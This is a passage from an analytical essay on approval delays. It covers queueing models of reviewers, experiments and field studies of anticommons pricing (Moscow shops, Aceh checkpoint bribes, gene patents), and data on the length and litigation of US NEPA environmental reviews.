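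This remedy works when the reviewers are all answering the same question. A fire inspector and a wildlife agency answer different questions, so it would make no sense to let three other agencies outvote the inspector on whether a hotel has enough fire doors. The screening model therefore fits layers of managers reviewing the same proposal better than a builder collecting permits from specialist agencies. Each added sign-off from a specialist may be the only check on a particular danger, so its value depends on how common and serious that danger is.

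### Waiting for a busy approver

Even an approver who never refuses a request takes time to approve it. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. The lecture notes for Boston University's *CS-350* (2003) give the usual assumptions that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times are also random, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

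Suppose the reviewer can handle μ requests a day and λ requests arrive each day. The average time from arrival to decision, including the review itself, is then 1/(μ − λ) days, according to a derivation in course material on MIT OpenCourseWare (2016). A new request finds L others in the system on average, so it leaves after L + 1 reviews, which take W = (L + 1)/μ days. Under Little's law, the average number in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends there, so L = λW. Substituting λW for L in the first equation and solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

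For a reviewer who can clear ten requests a day, the results are:

| Requests arriving each day | Average time to a decision | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 8 to 9.9 requests a day raises the workload by less than a quarter but makes the delay twenty times as long. At ten or more a day, the queue keeps growing as long as requests keep arriving. This is a general result, given in notes from the American University of Beirut (2024) for systems with any number of servers.

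The delay comes from irregular timing. If requests arrived at exact intervals and every review took the same time, nobody would wait, even at 9.9 requests a day. With random arrivals, the reviewer is sometimes idle and sometimes swamped, and she cannot use her idle hours to review requests that haven't arrived yet. The fuller her schedule, the longer she takes to clear the backlog from a busy period.

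Average waits also don't show how long the worst waits are. A table in lecture notes from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, gives the chance that a request waits more than 20 times as long as a review takes before its own review starts. For this reviewer, that means a wait of more than two days. The chance is 2% when she is busy 80% of the time and 35% when she is busy 95% of the time.

A new sign-off requirement can therefore delay people it does not concern. Suppose an office receives eight requests a day and takes about a tenth of a day to review each one. If a new rule sends it another 1.5 requests a day, the average time to a decision rises from half a day to two days for everyone who deals with that office. The added work may seem trivial to whoever wrote the rule, and that person, like the seller of green tickets, has no reason to count the loss it causes to others.

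Queues are easier to fix than holdouts. If the office that receives 9.9 requests a day hires enough help to clear 11 a day instead of 10, the average time to a decision falls from ten days to less than one. The model assumes that people don't adapt, but applicants may give up when the wait gets too long, or the reviewer may start rubber-stamping. Either response can keep the queue from growing without limit, whether the requests come from builders or from AI agents.

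### One after another or all at once

If five approvers each take half a day on average and review a request one after another, the applicant waits two and a half days. If they all review it at once, she waits only for the slowest, who takes about a day on average. Ten approvers would take five days in sequence but less than a day and a half if they worked at the same time.

The slowest of several approvers takes longer than a typical one, and planners who forget this make schedules that are too short. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, from the construction trade magazine ENR, calls this effect merge bias and notes that the developers of the standard scheduling methods knew of it. The clearance arithmetic also applies to deadlines. If ten offices work at once and each independently meets a 30-day deadline nine times out of ten, all ten meet it only 35% of the time.

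Parallel review also creates more work. In a sequence, a project that the first reviewer rejects never reaches the others. If each reviewer again approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and half the projects are good, three reviewers in sequence carry out about 205 reviews for every 100 projects, compared with 300 in parallel. Sah and Stiglitz point out that simultaneous review by a committee causes the least delay but needs the most reviews, while a hierarchy causes the most delay.

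Their comparison assumes that delay depends on the number of steps and that no queues form. When reviewers are busy, parallel review can be slower than sequential review. Suppose each of the three reviewers can handle ten projects a day and 9.5 arrive. In sequence, an approved project spends two days with the first reviewer. The second and third receive far fewer projects and take about a fifth of a day each, so the total is about 2.4 days. In parallel, each reviewer receives all 9.5 projects, and waiting for the slowest takes about three days. If only five projects arrive each day, parallel review is faster, at about a third of a day instead of nearly half. Parallel review therefore saves time only when reviewers have spare capacity, or when they reject so few projects that the order hardly affects their workload.

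Sequential approval takes much longer if each requested change sends the project back to the beginning, a particular risk in long chains such as the Pentagon's reviews. Suppose each approver sends back one project in five. With five approvers, a project needs about ten reviews on average before all five have accepted the same version. With ten approvers, it needs about 42. Persistence greatly improved the odds in Bowen's version of the Oakland problem, but here it also adds to the approvers' workload. In the five-approver chain, the first office reviews every project about three times on average, so an office that can handle ten reviews a day would fall steadily behind if just four new projects arrived each day.

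## Tests of the ownership theory: Moscow shops, laboratory games, Aceh checkpoints and gene patents

The pricing model predicts that a resource with several owners will cost too much in total and be underused. Heller started from Moscow, where this seemed to be happening on every main street, though a later critic doubts that divided ownership was the reason.

### Who could keep a Moscow shop empty

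In the Soviet Union the state owned all land, and many agencies administered the rights to use it. State property had the strongest legal protection and personal property the weakest. The more protected a building was, the more officials had to approve any new use of it. These vetoes mattered little in practice while the agencies had little independence. After the Soviet collapse, many agencies kept their authority and could now refuse approval or charge for it.

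Heller sorted the parties with a say over a commercial building into owners, users, regulators and "balance-sheet holders", which listed the building in their accounts. He identified thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies that had some role in deciding how commercial property was used. A trader needed the agreement of everyone who held a right in a shop. Typically, one party might hold the right to sell it, another the right to receive the proceeds, and others the rights to lease it, collect the rent or occupy it.

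A kiosk stood on the pavement, so its owner had no such bundle of rights to assemble. He had to pay off officials, but Heller thought shops faced the same extortion, which left the divided rights as the main difference. Heller saw a similar pattern elsewhere in the city. Ordinary flats, which only the residents had a claim to, passed quickly into private hands. Communal flats, where several families shared a kitchen and a bathroom, took much longer to turn back into single homes. Private cars had the weakest protection under Soviet law, and many of their owners became taxi drivers as soon as it was legal.

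### Sawers's rival explanation

In 2010 the lawyer Sawers argued in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that Moscow's kiosks could be explained without a special theory. He began by noting that empty shops were often reported, but no figure exists for their number. Nobody took an accurate census of the kiosks either, though the mayor put their number at 16,000 in 1993. Without a count, nobody can check whether the shops with the most rights holders were the most likely to be empty.

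Kiosks are also less unusual than they looked to Western visitors. Informal traders dominate retail in most low-income countries, and few of those countries have such tangled rights over city property. Moscow's traders needed huts because they could not leave their goods on a snowy pavement. Small firms were also scarce throughout the Russian economy, with 5.6 per thousand people compared with 45 in the European Union. Sawers argues that if divided rights over shops were the main obstacle, firms in other lines of business should have multiplied.

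His own explanation rests on several burdens that a small, movable business could bear better than a shop:

- Bank credit came to 13% of national income in Russia, compared with 120% in developed economies, and small businesses could hardly get any. A trader might scrape together enough cash to stock a kiosk. A lender who could not rely on the courts could at least tow the kiosk away if he didn't repay.
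- Tax inspectors had almost unlimited power to assess taxes and penalties, and they found it easier to visit a fixed address than to chase a business that moved. In 1995 Moscow firms had to file 23 different tax forms every quarter.
- Officials set their bribes by how rich the victim looked, and a kiosk held little stock. Its owner could also move to another district. When a crackdown drove kiosks out of some parts of Moscow, they reappeared in others.
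- Nine in ten Russian managers reported extortion by organized crime, and a growing firm was more exposed to it.

Poland also had kiosks after communism fell, but they disappeared within a year as traders moved into vacant shops. Sawers attributes this to easier credit, lower taxes, more reliable courts and much less crime, since only 8% of Polish managers reported paying for protection. The comparison is suggestive, but he did not establish how many parties had a say over a shop in Warsaw. If a Polish shop typically had one owner, the Polish experience fits Heller's theory as well as it fits Sawers's. The difference in credit was also fairly small, at 20% of national income in Poland compared with 13% in Russia.

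Sawers is more convincing about why there were so many kiosks than about why the shops behind them were empty. Lack of credit explains why a trader would start with a kiosk, but not why a shop would stay empty, since someone with full control of it could cut the rent or let the space to several traders. Sawers could reply that a fixed address attracted inspectors and gangs whatever the rent, but then whether a shop stayed empty would depend on how much they demanded.

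On that point his evidence puts him closer to Heller than he admits. He treats corruption as a rival explanation to the anticommons because a fire inspector, for example, holds no property right in the shop. But the inspector could close a shop that refused to bribe him, and each agency set its bribes to maximize its own revenue, as the sellers of green and red tickets do. In Soviet times the party kept bribery organized so that a citizen did not have to bribe several offices for the same thing, but after the collapse every office charged separately.

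Kiosks needed consent from forty government agencies, according to one account that Sawers cites, compared with the thirteen bodies on Heller's list, yet they still filled the streets. In parts of Moscow, middlemen sold a full set of permits for as little as $100. Kiosk owners told reporters that they preferred the mafia to the state because it named its price at the start and did not come back for more. The mafia took 5 to 10% of profits, while the state took half or more. Needing many approvals therefore did not stop a business whose owner could buy them all in one place, or could leave.

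Heller's case therefore shows how divided rights can keep a building empty, but not how often they did. Heller claimed that shops would stay empty even with clear rights, honest officials and sound courts. Sawers points out that Russia in the 1990s had none of these, so evidence from Moscow could not be used to test the claim.

### What sellers ask for when a buyer needs them all

A laboratory experiment can exclude the bribes, the gangs and the credit shortage. In *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, Depoorter and Vanneste questioned about 300 first-year law, politics and economics students at Ghent University in Belgium. Each student imagined owning one of five parts of a resource, each with a market value of $50. The student then had to name a selling price for a buyer who wanted to combine some of the parts.

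Depoorter and Vanneste kept the number of owners at five and varied how many of the five parts the buyer needed, with 20 students for each version. A buyer who needs only two parts can turn to another owner if one asks too much, but when he needs all five, each owner has a veto.

| Parts the buyer needs | Average price asked for each | Total for the parts needed | Their market value |
|---|---|---|---|
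| 2 of 5 | $64.6 | $129 | $100 |
| 3 of 5 | $69.5 | $209 | $150 |
| 4 of 5 | $76.3 | $305 | $200 |
| 5 of 5 | $100.1 | $501 | $250 |

The largest jump comes at the last step, when every part becomes essential and the sellers no longer compete. The students differed widely and the groups were small, but another 20 students who answered all four versions produced almost the same pattern.

Depoorter and Vanneste then told 84 other students how much the buyer stood to gain from combining all five parts. The average student asked for about a quarter of the gain, and that share stayed about the same whether the gain was $300, $10,000 or somewhere in between. With five sellers, the prices therefore added up to more than the entire gain. When the gain was $10,000, they totaled $12,300.

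Uncertain projects did worse in one version of the experiment. When the buyer had only a 10% chance of making any gain, students still thought mainly about what he would gain if he succeeded, and each asked for an average of 14% of that amount. Together they wanted about seven times the project's expected value. When the chance fell to 1%, they wanted 57 times its expected value. Depoorter and Vanneste conclude that scattered rights are especially bad for risky ventures, such as developing new medicines.

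Their last survey gives less support to that conclusion. The students knew only a range for the buyer's gain, such as $1,000 to $5,000, which is closer to what a landowner knows about a developer's plans. For the larger projects, each asked for 17.5% of the average gain. Five such prices total 87.5%, so a buyer with an average project could have paid them all and kept 12.5% of the gain.

Nobody in these surveys received the price they named, and most students had no chance to lower it after a refusal. The figures are therefore best read as opening prices, which may be higher than the respondents would finally have accepted. Depoorter and Vanneste argue, with support from earlier research, that opening prices tend to influence where a negotiation ends, but the surveys don't show how many of these sales would have failed.

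### Taking too much and asking too much

In Buchanan and Yoon's model, the commons and the anticommons are symmetrical and equally wasteful. *From "Tragedy" to "Disaster"* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006) tests whether people behave equally badly in both.

Thirty psychology students, in ten groups of three, played a board game much like Monopoly, with 20,000 euros of play money each. Each group jointly owned two amusement parks. In the first park, a commons, every player could take as much money as she liked on every seventh turn, but every 2,000 euros taken removed one attraction. In the second, an anticommons, a player could buy a section for herself if her bid exceeded the sum of the prices that the other two demanded.

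On average, players took 4,523 euros from the commons each time and asked for 26,797 euros to give up their claim on a section of the anticommons. A buyer facing two sellers at that average price would have had to pay more than 53,000 euros, well over twice her starting money. A section with four attractions was worth 8,000 euros at the end of the game, plus any visitor fees collected before then. Only one group sold both sections before the game ended.

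The two averages measure slightly different things. Money that a player took from the first park was gone for good, while an excessive price in the second park destroyed nothing and the player could lower it seven turns later. The sellers also gave up future income, so some of the difference may be reasonable compensation for that loss.

The second experiment made the two situations more alike. The 258 undergraduates who took part read about either a forest or an oil well with five co-owners. In the anticommons version, one co-owner wanted to use part of the resource and needed permission from the other four. Each student played one of the four and chose a price between 0 and 60,000 euros. A table showed that a price of 10,000 euros or less guaranteed a sale, and that each further 5,000 euros reduced the chance of a sale by ten percentage points. In the commons version, the student chose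 how much to take, and the same percentages gave the chance that the resource would recover.

| Scenario | Average price asked (anticommons) | Average amount taken (commons) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil well | €27,397 | €17,706 |
| Forest | €29,151 | €17,553 |

Vanneste and colleagues conclude that if a commons leads to tragedy, an anticommons may lead to disaster. The table the students saw suggests a milder reading. A student who asked for 10,000 euros was sure to get it. One who asked for 30,000 had a 60% chance of getting it, which averages 18,000, and no other price in the table had a higher average. The students asked for 27,000 and 29,000 on average, roughly what a self-interested seller would charge. The students in the commons, by contrast, departed from self-interest. They took less than a third of the 60,000 euros that someone who cared only about this year's income would have taken.

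People therefore seem to hold back when they take from a shared stock, but see much less reason to do so when they set a price. Vanneste and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Someone who overuses a forest knows she is harming the other users, while someone who refuses to sell a right feels she is only keeping what is hers. The loss from a refused sale is also harder to see, because it consists of gains that were never made.

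Both studies used Belgian students and imaginary money. Such experiments remain scarce, according to De Kwaadsteniet, Gross and van Dijk (2023) in *A "More-is-Better" heuristic in anticommons dilemmas*. In their own experiments, the players earned real money. Two sellers each held part of a four-piece jigsaw puzzle, and a buyer needed all four pieces to earn a bonus of 20 points. If only one seller agreed, the buyer still had to pay that seller but earned no bonus. In the first of three experiments, 41 groups played for 20 rounds, and everyone learned after each round what the others had asked and offered.

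In some groups, one seller held more pieces than the other. Sellers with more pieces asked for more, and buyers offered them more, even though three pieces are as useless as one without the rest. A mistaken idea of what a veto is worth need not prevent a deal, and so cause underuse, if both sides share it, but here it left the seller with fewer pieces worse off.

### Bribes on the roads of Aceh

The best test of the pricing model comes from bribes paid by truck drivers in Indonesia. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, sent surveyors to ride along on 304 trips. The surveyors saw drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff, or about 20 per trip.

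Each officer resembles a ticket seller, because the driver has to satisfy all of them to deliver his load. The routes ran through two provinces, Aceh and North Sumatra. During the study, the government was withdrawing troops and police from Aceh under a peace agreement with the province's separatists, and many checkpoints there disappeared. The government made no such withdrawal from North Sumatra, so Olken and Barron could see how officers there changed their demands when drivers had fewer other officers to pay.

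The parking lot's numbers show what different explanations of the bribes would predict if the number of checkpoints fell from ten to five:

| How officers set the bribe | Bribe at each checkpoint | Total for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Each charges a customary fee | Stays the same | Halves |
| One commander sets all the bribes | Doubles, from 5 to 10 | Stays at 50 |
| Each sets his own bribe to earn the most | Rises from 9.1 to 16.7 | Falls from 90.9 to 83.3 |

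Officers at the remaining checkpoints raised their demands, but not by enough to replace what drivers no longer paid in Aceh, so the total fell. This is how separate monopolists would behave, and it is hard to explain in other ways. Bribes fixed by custom would not have changed because of a peace agreement in the next province, and a commander who took a cut of every bribe would have kept the total the same.

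Olken and Barron also found signs of hold-up, where a later party exploits what someone has already spent. A driver close to his destination would waste the fuel he has used and the bribes he has paid if he turned back, so an officer there can ask for more.

The officers charged some kinds of driver more than others, and some officers gave drivers the option of making a fixed payment in return for a lower charge. Such schemes can reduce the waste from high prices, because a seller who charges each customer what that customer will pay has less reason to price anyone out.

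The study is strong evidence about prices and weaker evidence about underuse. It covers only trips that went ahead, so the data don't measure how many shipments never left because the payments were too high. Still, the result suggests that removing only some of the vetoes may do little to solve an anticommons. With the parking lot's numbers, closing half the checkpoints cuts the driver's cost by only 8%, because the remaining officers raise their prices. Putting all ten under one profit-maximizing commander would cut it by 45%. Officials who cannot take money have no price to raise, but an agency with discretion over its standards could similarly become stricter when another agency withdraws.

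### Gene patents

In 1998 Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the theory to medicine in a short *Science* article, *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* Publicly funded biologists had once left most of their findings free to use. By the 1990s, universities and companies were patenting genes and research methods long before anyone had a product to sell. A firm that wanted to develop a product might need licences from many patent owners. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic test that depends on several patented stretches of one chromosome, each with a different owner. Heller and Eisenberg also expected bargaining to be difficult because, as Depoorter and Vanneste note, scientists tend to overvalue their own discoveries. More patents on early research could therefore lead to fewer treatments.

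Other researchers have tested the theory in several ways, with conflicting results. In *View from the Bench*, Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2005) surveyed about 400 biomedical researchers in universities and other non-profit laboratories on how patents had affected their work. Only about 1% reported that someone else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none reported abandoning a project because of one. Projects that researchers never started because of a patent are harder to detect with a survey.

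Murray and Stern looked for an effect of patents on research that scientists themselves might not notice. Their 2007 article, *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, used discoveries that appeared both in a journal and in a patent application. The patent office usually grants a patent some years after the journal article comes out, so each discovery is unpatented for a while and then patented. After the grant, other scientists cited the journal article 10 to 20% less often than expected from comparable articles. If citations are a fair measure of how much others build on the work, that is a real but modest loss.

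Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied what happened when US courts invalidated patents. Courts do not choose these patents at random, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore used the appeals court's random assignment of judges, some of whom are readier than others to find a patent invalid. Invalidation raised later citations to the patent by about half on average. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals. It came entirely from small firms building on large firms' patents. This suggests that licensing works reasonably well in many fields but breaks down between particular kinds of parties.

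The most reassuring result came from research on human genes, which were at the centre of the original worry. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. On average, a patent had no important effect on later research into the gene or on the development of products from it. They also found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before the patent, so a comparison that ignored this would mix the effect of the patent with the effect of the gene's value.

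These results count against the idea that patents had brought biomedical research to a standstill. They are less decisive about patent thickets, because most of them measure the effect of a single patent. In the parking lot example, removing one of two ticket sellers raises the number of cars by half, from 33 to 50, while removing one of ten raises it by only a tenth, from 9 to 10. Removing one veto achieves less when there are many, so a small effect from one patent could mean either that patents do little harm or that many others still block the research.

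### Researchers who ignore the veto

The survey by Walsh and his co-authors suggests that academic laboratories kept working because most researchers went ahead without checking for patents. Only about 5% regularly checked whether anyone held a patent on what they were using.

University scientists had no legal right to use patented inventions without permission. In 2002 a US appeals court ruled in *Madey v. Duke University* that university research has almost no exemption from patent law. But most patent owners have little reason to enforce their rights. Use inside a laboratory is hard to detect, and a university that sells nothing owes little in damages. A lawsuit is also expensive and antagonizes scientists whose work may make the patent more valuable.

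The same scientists had more trouble getting physical materials such as cell lines and laboratory animals. Roughly a fifth of their requests to other laboratories for such materials failed. A scientist can use a patented method unless the patent owner acts to stop her, but she can't use another laboratory's mouse unless that laboratory sends it, so the laboratory can stop her by ignoring her request.

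Ignoring a patent becomes riskier as research approaches the market. A company that sells a genetic test advertises it, earns money that a court can award to the patent owner, and has investors who will ask about licences before they pay for development. Building without a permit is even riskier, because inspectors can easily see an unauthorized bridge and a bank is unlikely to lend money for one. A project that needs a permit therefore usually has to wait for it.

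## What federal records show about the length of US environmental review

A US project's wait for environmental review depends mostly on the type of review. Most projects need only a categorical exclusion, the lightest type. Since 2010, the few that need a full environmental impact statement have typically waited two to four years, and some have waited more than fifteen.

The fullest count of these statements is the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council, a White House office that oversees how agencies apply NEPA, covered 1,903 statements completed in those years. It measured the time from the notice of intent, which publicly announces the start of a review, to the publication of the final statement.

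| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished in two years or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Over the fifteen years, agencies finished 118 statements within a year and another 424 within two, together 28% of the total. Another 15 statements took between 13 and 14 years.

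The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) credits the administration with cutting the median review time by eight months compared with the previous four years. The figure is correct, but the median had already fallen from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 3.1 in 2017–2020. Much of an administration's record also depends on reviews that began under its predecessor. For example, a statement issued in early 2021 after two and a half years of work was started in 2018.

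### Why "nearly five years" and "about two years" are both in use

In August 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cut the average time for an environmental impact statement from four years to two, according to *EPA Proposal Puts NEPA Reviews On Faster Track* (Jones, 2026). Five months earlier, *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026) reported that these statements already usually take about two years. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) puts the average at over four years, and "nearly five" is also commonly cited. All of these figures have a basis in federal records.

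Most of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. Suppose five reviews take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 years. The median, or middle value, is 2 years. The mean is 5 years, because the 17-year review accounts for most of the total. Impact statements follow the same pattern, with many fairly quick reviews and a few extremely slow ones.

The highest figures cited come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), which covered 1,276 statements. Reviews took a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and another quarter took more than 6. Two took 21 and 25 years, but they barely raise the mean, which is high because of the slowest quarter as a whole.

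The end point has also changed. The 2020 count ran to the record of decision, the document in which the agency announces what it will do. The 2025 count stops at the final statement, partly because the two-year deadline that Congress set in 2023 also ends there. The two documents are typically 2.8 months apart.

The period matters more than the end point, since recent reviews have been faster:

| Statements covered | Measured to | Median | Mean |
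|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Record of decision | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2010–2018 | Final statement | 3.2 years | not given |
| 2021–2024 | Record of decision | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 2024 | Final statement | 2.2 years | not given |

"Nearly five years" is the mean time to a decision in the 2010s, rounded up, while "about two years" is the median time to a final environmental impact statement in 2024.

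A working group of environmental consultants and lawyers measured review times for 122 final statements from 2024, and its results differ from the council's for the same year. Nicholson (2025), in *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, gives the group's median as 2.8 years and its mean as 4.4. The group included supplemental statements, which update an earlier review, and the council left them out, which may partly explain the difference. The report's table shows that 33% of the 2024 statements took two years or less and 52.5% took three years or less, though one passage gives 52.5% as the share within two years.

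The median and the mean can show opposite trends. The Council on Environmental Quality's median fell between 2023 and 2024, while the mean in Nicholson's report rose by about three months. An unusually high share of the statements finished in 2024 had been under way for more than fourteen years, and completing them raised the mean without slowing any current review. The Forest Service produced both the fastest statement of the year, in 203 days, and the slowest, in 17 years.

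The median better represents a typical review, as the council argues, but developers and lenders also need to know about unusually slow ones. In the example of five reviews, one project accounts for 17 of the 25 years of waiting, and nobody could have been sure at the start which project it would be. A bank that finances a power line therefore has to allow for its project being the slow one.

### What a count of finished reviews leaves out

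All of these figures cover only completed reviews. They exclude reviews still under way and those that an agency cancelled or an applicant abandoned, which could be the ones that went worst.

Leaving out unfinished reviews can make the process look faster than it is. Suppose an agency opens in 2020 and starts 100 reviews a year, of which 60 will take two years and 40 will take six. In 2024 someone looks at the reviews the agency has finished and finds that every one took two years. The true average is 3.6 years, but none of the six-year reviews will be finished before 2026.

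The same method can also make the process look slower. Suppose instead that half of all reviews take two years and half take ten, and that agencies used to start 200 a year but now start 100. This year they finish 50 quick reviews from the recent, smaller batch and 100 slow ones from the older, larger batch. The reviews finished this year took an average of 7.3 years, although the average for reviews started in any given year is 6. The actual record resembles this case, because the number of final statements fell from 306 in 2004 to 78 in 2023, according to Nicholson, before rising to 123 in 2024.

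The Council on Environmental Quality accepts that its method is retrospective and recommends survival analysis, which follows all cases begun in a given year and includes those that are still unfinished. Medical researchers use it because patients who are still alive when a trial ends also provide information.

The recorded time may also start late, because some agencies consult other offices, collect environmental data and ask the applicant for studies before the notice of intent. Alex Herrgott, who led the federal council on permitting in Donald Trump's first term, told Soraghan that these tasks used to take months and did not appear in the official figures. If an agency moves a six-month study from after the notice to before it, the recorded time falls by six months, but the applicant waits just as long.

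The recorded length of a review also includes time when no work was being done. A review may pause because the applicant ran out of money, the design changed or a new administration lost interest. Agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses, so the Council on Environmental Quality could not subtract them.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thin. In March 2026, Ted Boling, a lawyer who spent decades working on permits in government, told Soraghan that federal agencies had not released enough solid data to tell whether the process as a whole was getting faster. *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (Hochman, 2026), an independent tracker, adds newer filings to the council's data, but some of those records have no start date, so it's impossible to calculate how long those reviews took.

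Several partial figures suggest that agencies have sped up. Herrgott says developers report reaching the draft stage 30 to 50% faster. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners found that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, cut the time between the end of environmental review and its vote from 178 days under President Biden to 102 days under President Trump by December 2025. That wait is not part of the review itself. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) cites emergency procedures at the Interior Department that can permit energy and mining projects in under 28 days, but a record of completed projects would be needed to show how long they usually take.

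### Most reviews are brief, and large projects get the long ones

Impact statements attract most of the attention, but the Council on Environmental Quality estimates that about 99% of NEPA reviews are categorical exclusions or environmental assessments. Nobody has government-wide data on how long those take. The Department of Transportation gives an average of 9.6 months for environmental assessments, but only for those it both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which excludes any that took more than three years.

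The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre, gathered more than 120,000 NEPA documents into a new machine-readable collection. Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit that promotes zero-emission energy, analysed the energy reviews in it (Zapatka and Landau, 2026, *NEPA by the Numbers*). Of some 32,000 reviews, 91% were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks.

Nearly all of those reviews came from the Department of Energy (about 19,400) and the Bureau of Land Management (about 11,400), the only agencies for which the collection has a substantially complete set of the lighter reviews. The 91% figure therefore describes these two agencies well but may not hold for others, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which handles many permits for work in rivers and wetlands.

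Many of the exclusions also involve little or no construction, such as administrative tasks, small changes to existing facilities and research grants. A high share of exclusions can mean that an agency is using them for projects that deserve a closer look. Zapatka and Landau point out that the data show which review an agency chose but not whether it chose correctly.

For low-carbon projects that needed a standard impact statement, the median time from start to decision was 1,087 days, or just under three years. The median for all solar impact statements was shorter, at 21 months. For "tiered" statements, in which the agency reuses an earlier study of a whole region or programme to review a single site, the median was 593 days, not counting the time the earlier study took. Zapatka and Landau warn that these samples are small and include only reviews with complete dates.

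Agencies mostly reserve the full review for large projects. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity were more likely to get one, as the law intends. A percentage of reviews can therefore mislead about how much construction is waiting. Suppose an office approves 99 repairs worth $100,000 each within a week and spends four years on a transmission line worth $1 billion. It has handled 99% of its reviews quickly, but 99% of the money has waited for years. McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* includes estimates counted by the dollar, such as eight to nine years for a dollar invested in mining to get through permitting.

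About 95% of solar capacity is on private land, where projects usually need no federal decision and so avoid federal review. The law professor David Adelman found that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 required an impact statement. His figure covers only built projects, so it leaves out any that failed during review or that the prospect of review deterred.

In a survey of 50 developers by the clean-energy company Crux, 82% said they had changed a project's planned site to avoid needing a federal permit, according to PV Tech's *Federal permitting delays in the US could drive cost of renewable energy*. The sample is small, and people who dislike a rule may exaggerate its effect. Still, if even half as many had moved a project, the burden of impact statements would partly explain why there are so few. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants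 faster permitting, calls the projects that nobody attempts an "invisible graveyard". These projects leave no record, so their number could be large or close to zero.

### How often opponents sue, and how the cases end

Estimates of how often opponents take a NEPA review to court differ by a factor of more than a hundred, because they divide the lawsuits by different totals:

| Group of reviews or projects | Share that ended up in court |
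|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions | 0.22% |
| Wind and solar projects, 2010–2021 | 1.5% |
| Large energy and transport projects with an impact statement finished in 2010–2018 | 28% |

Defenders of the law often cite the lowest figure for how often reviews are challenged. The Institute for Progress objects that this figure includes roughly 230,000 categorical exclusions a year, almost none of which anyone would think to challenge. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* gives the rate for wind and solar projects, most of which had no impact statement to challenge.

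The highest rate comes from the Stanford researchers Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson. According to Reason's *It's Time To Reform Environmental Litigation* (2024), they followed 171 energy and 184 transport projects after their impact statements were final, and about 100 of the 355 ended up in court. This rate is the right one for planning a major pipeline or highway, while the first rate suits minor work such as replacing a roof on a federal building.

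Plaintiffs file about 100 to 150 new NEPA lawsuits a year, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *NEPA Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews*. Only some reach an appeals court. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, counted 32 substantive appeals rulings in 2025, compared with an average of 23 a year from 2006 to 2024. Nearly half of the rulings since 2006 came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, where the federal government owns a lot of land.

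Agencies usually win appeals over their environmental reviews. Of the 2025 appeals that three lawyers scored, agencies won 71% outright, lost three and got a mixed result in six. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* is a systematic review of such appeals, and McKinsey reports that agencies won 80% of those decided between 2013 and 2022. A loss does not always stop the project. Judges had to decide on a remedy in three of the 2025 appeals, and each time they left the agency's approval in force while the agency corrected its review.

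These win rates don't show that most of the suits were baseless. Agencies can redo a weak review instead of defending it, so the appeals that judges decide are not a fair sample of all challenges. Research at the University of Utah found that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs, and the university's *Agency Action & Permitting Publications* page presents this as a sign that these groups do not sue merely to cause delay.

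A lawsuit can delay a project for a long time even if it fails. Liscow gives a median of 18 months for cases that opponents lose, and McKinsey gives an average of 4.2 years for cases that go to appeal. Opponents can bring most NEPA challenges up to six years after the decision, which worries lenders, according to the law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026).

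The threat of a lawsuit may affect reviews that never go to court. Judges mostly defer to an agency's scientific conclusions but can still find that it failed to consider something. Agencies respond by considering everything, which Bennon and Wilson call "litigation proofing". In passages that appear in Forest Policy Pub's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023), they suggest that how long a permit takes may depend less on expected environmental damage than on whether the project has opponents with the money to sue.

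The length of the documents fits that account. The average impact statement grew from 270 pages in 1977–78 to 668 in 2013–2017, or 1,703 with appendices, according to *Why Is It So Hard to Build Things in America?*, Swedroe's essay on a new paper by the law professor Nicholas Bagley. Longer documents may also reflect better science or larger projects. But the extra work does seem to help in court, which gives officials good reason to write more. Danko and her co-authors found that in 2025 agencies won outright in 83% of the appeals about impact statements and 60% of those about the shorter environmental assessments, though there were only 12 and 15 such cases.

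### What takes the time

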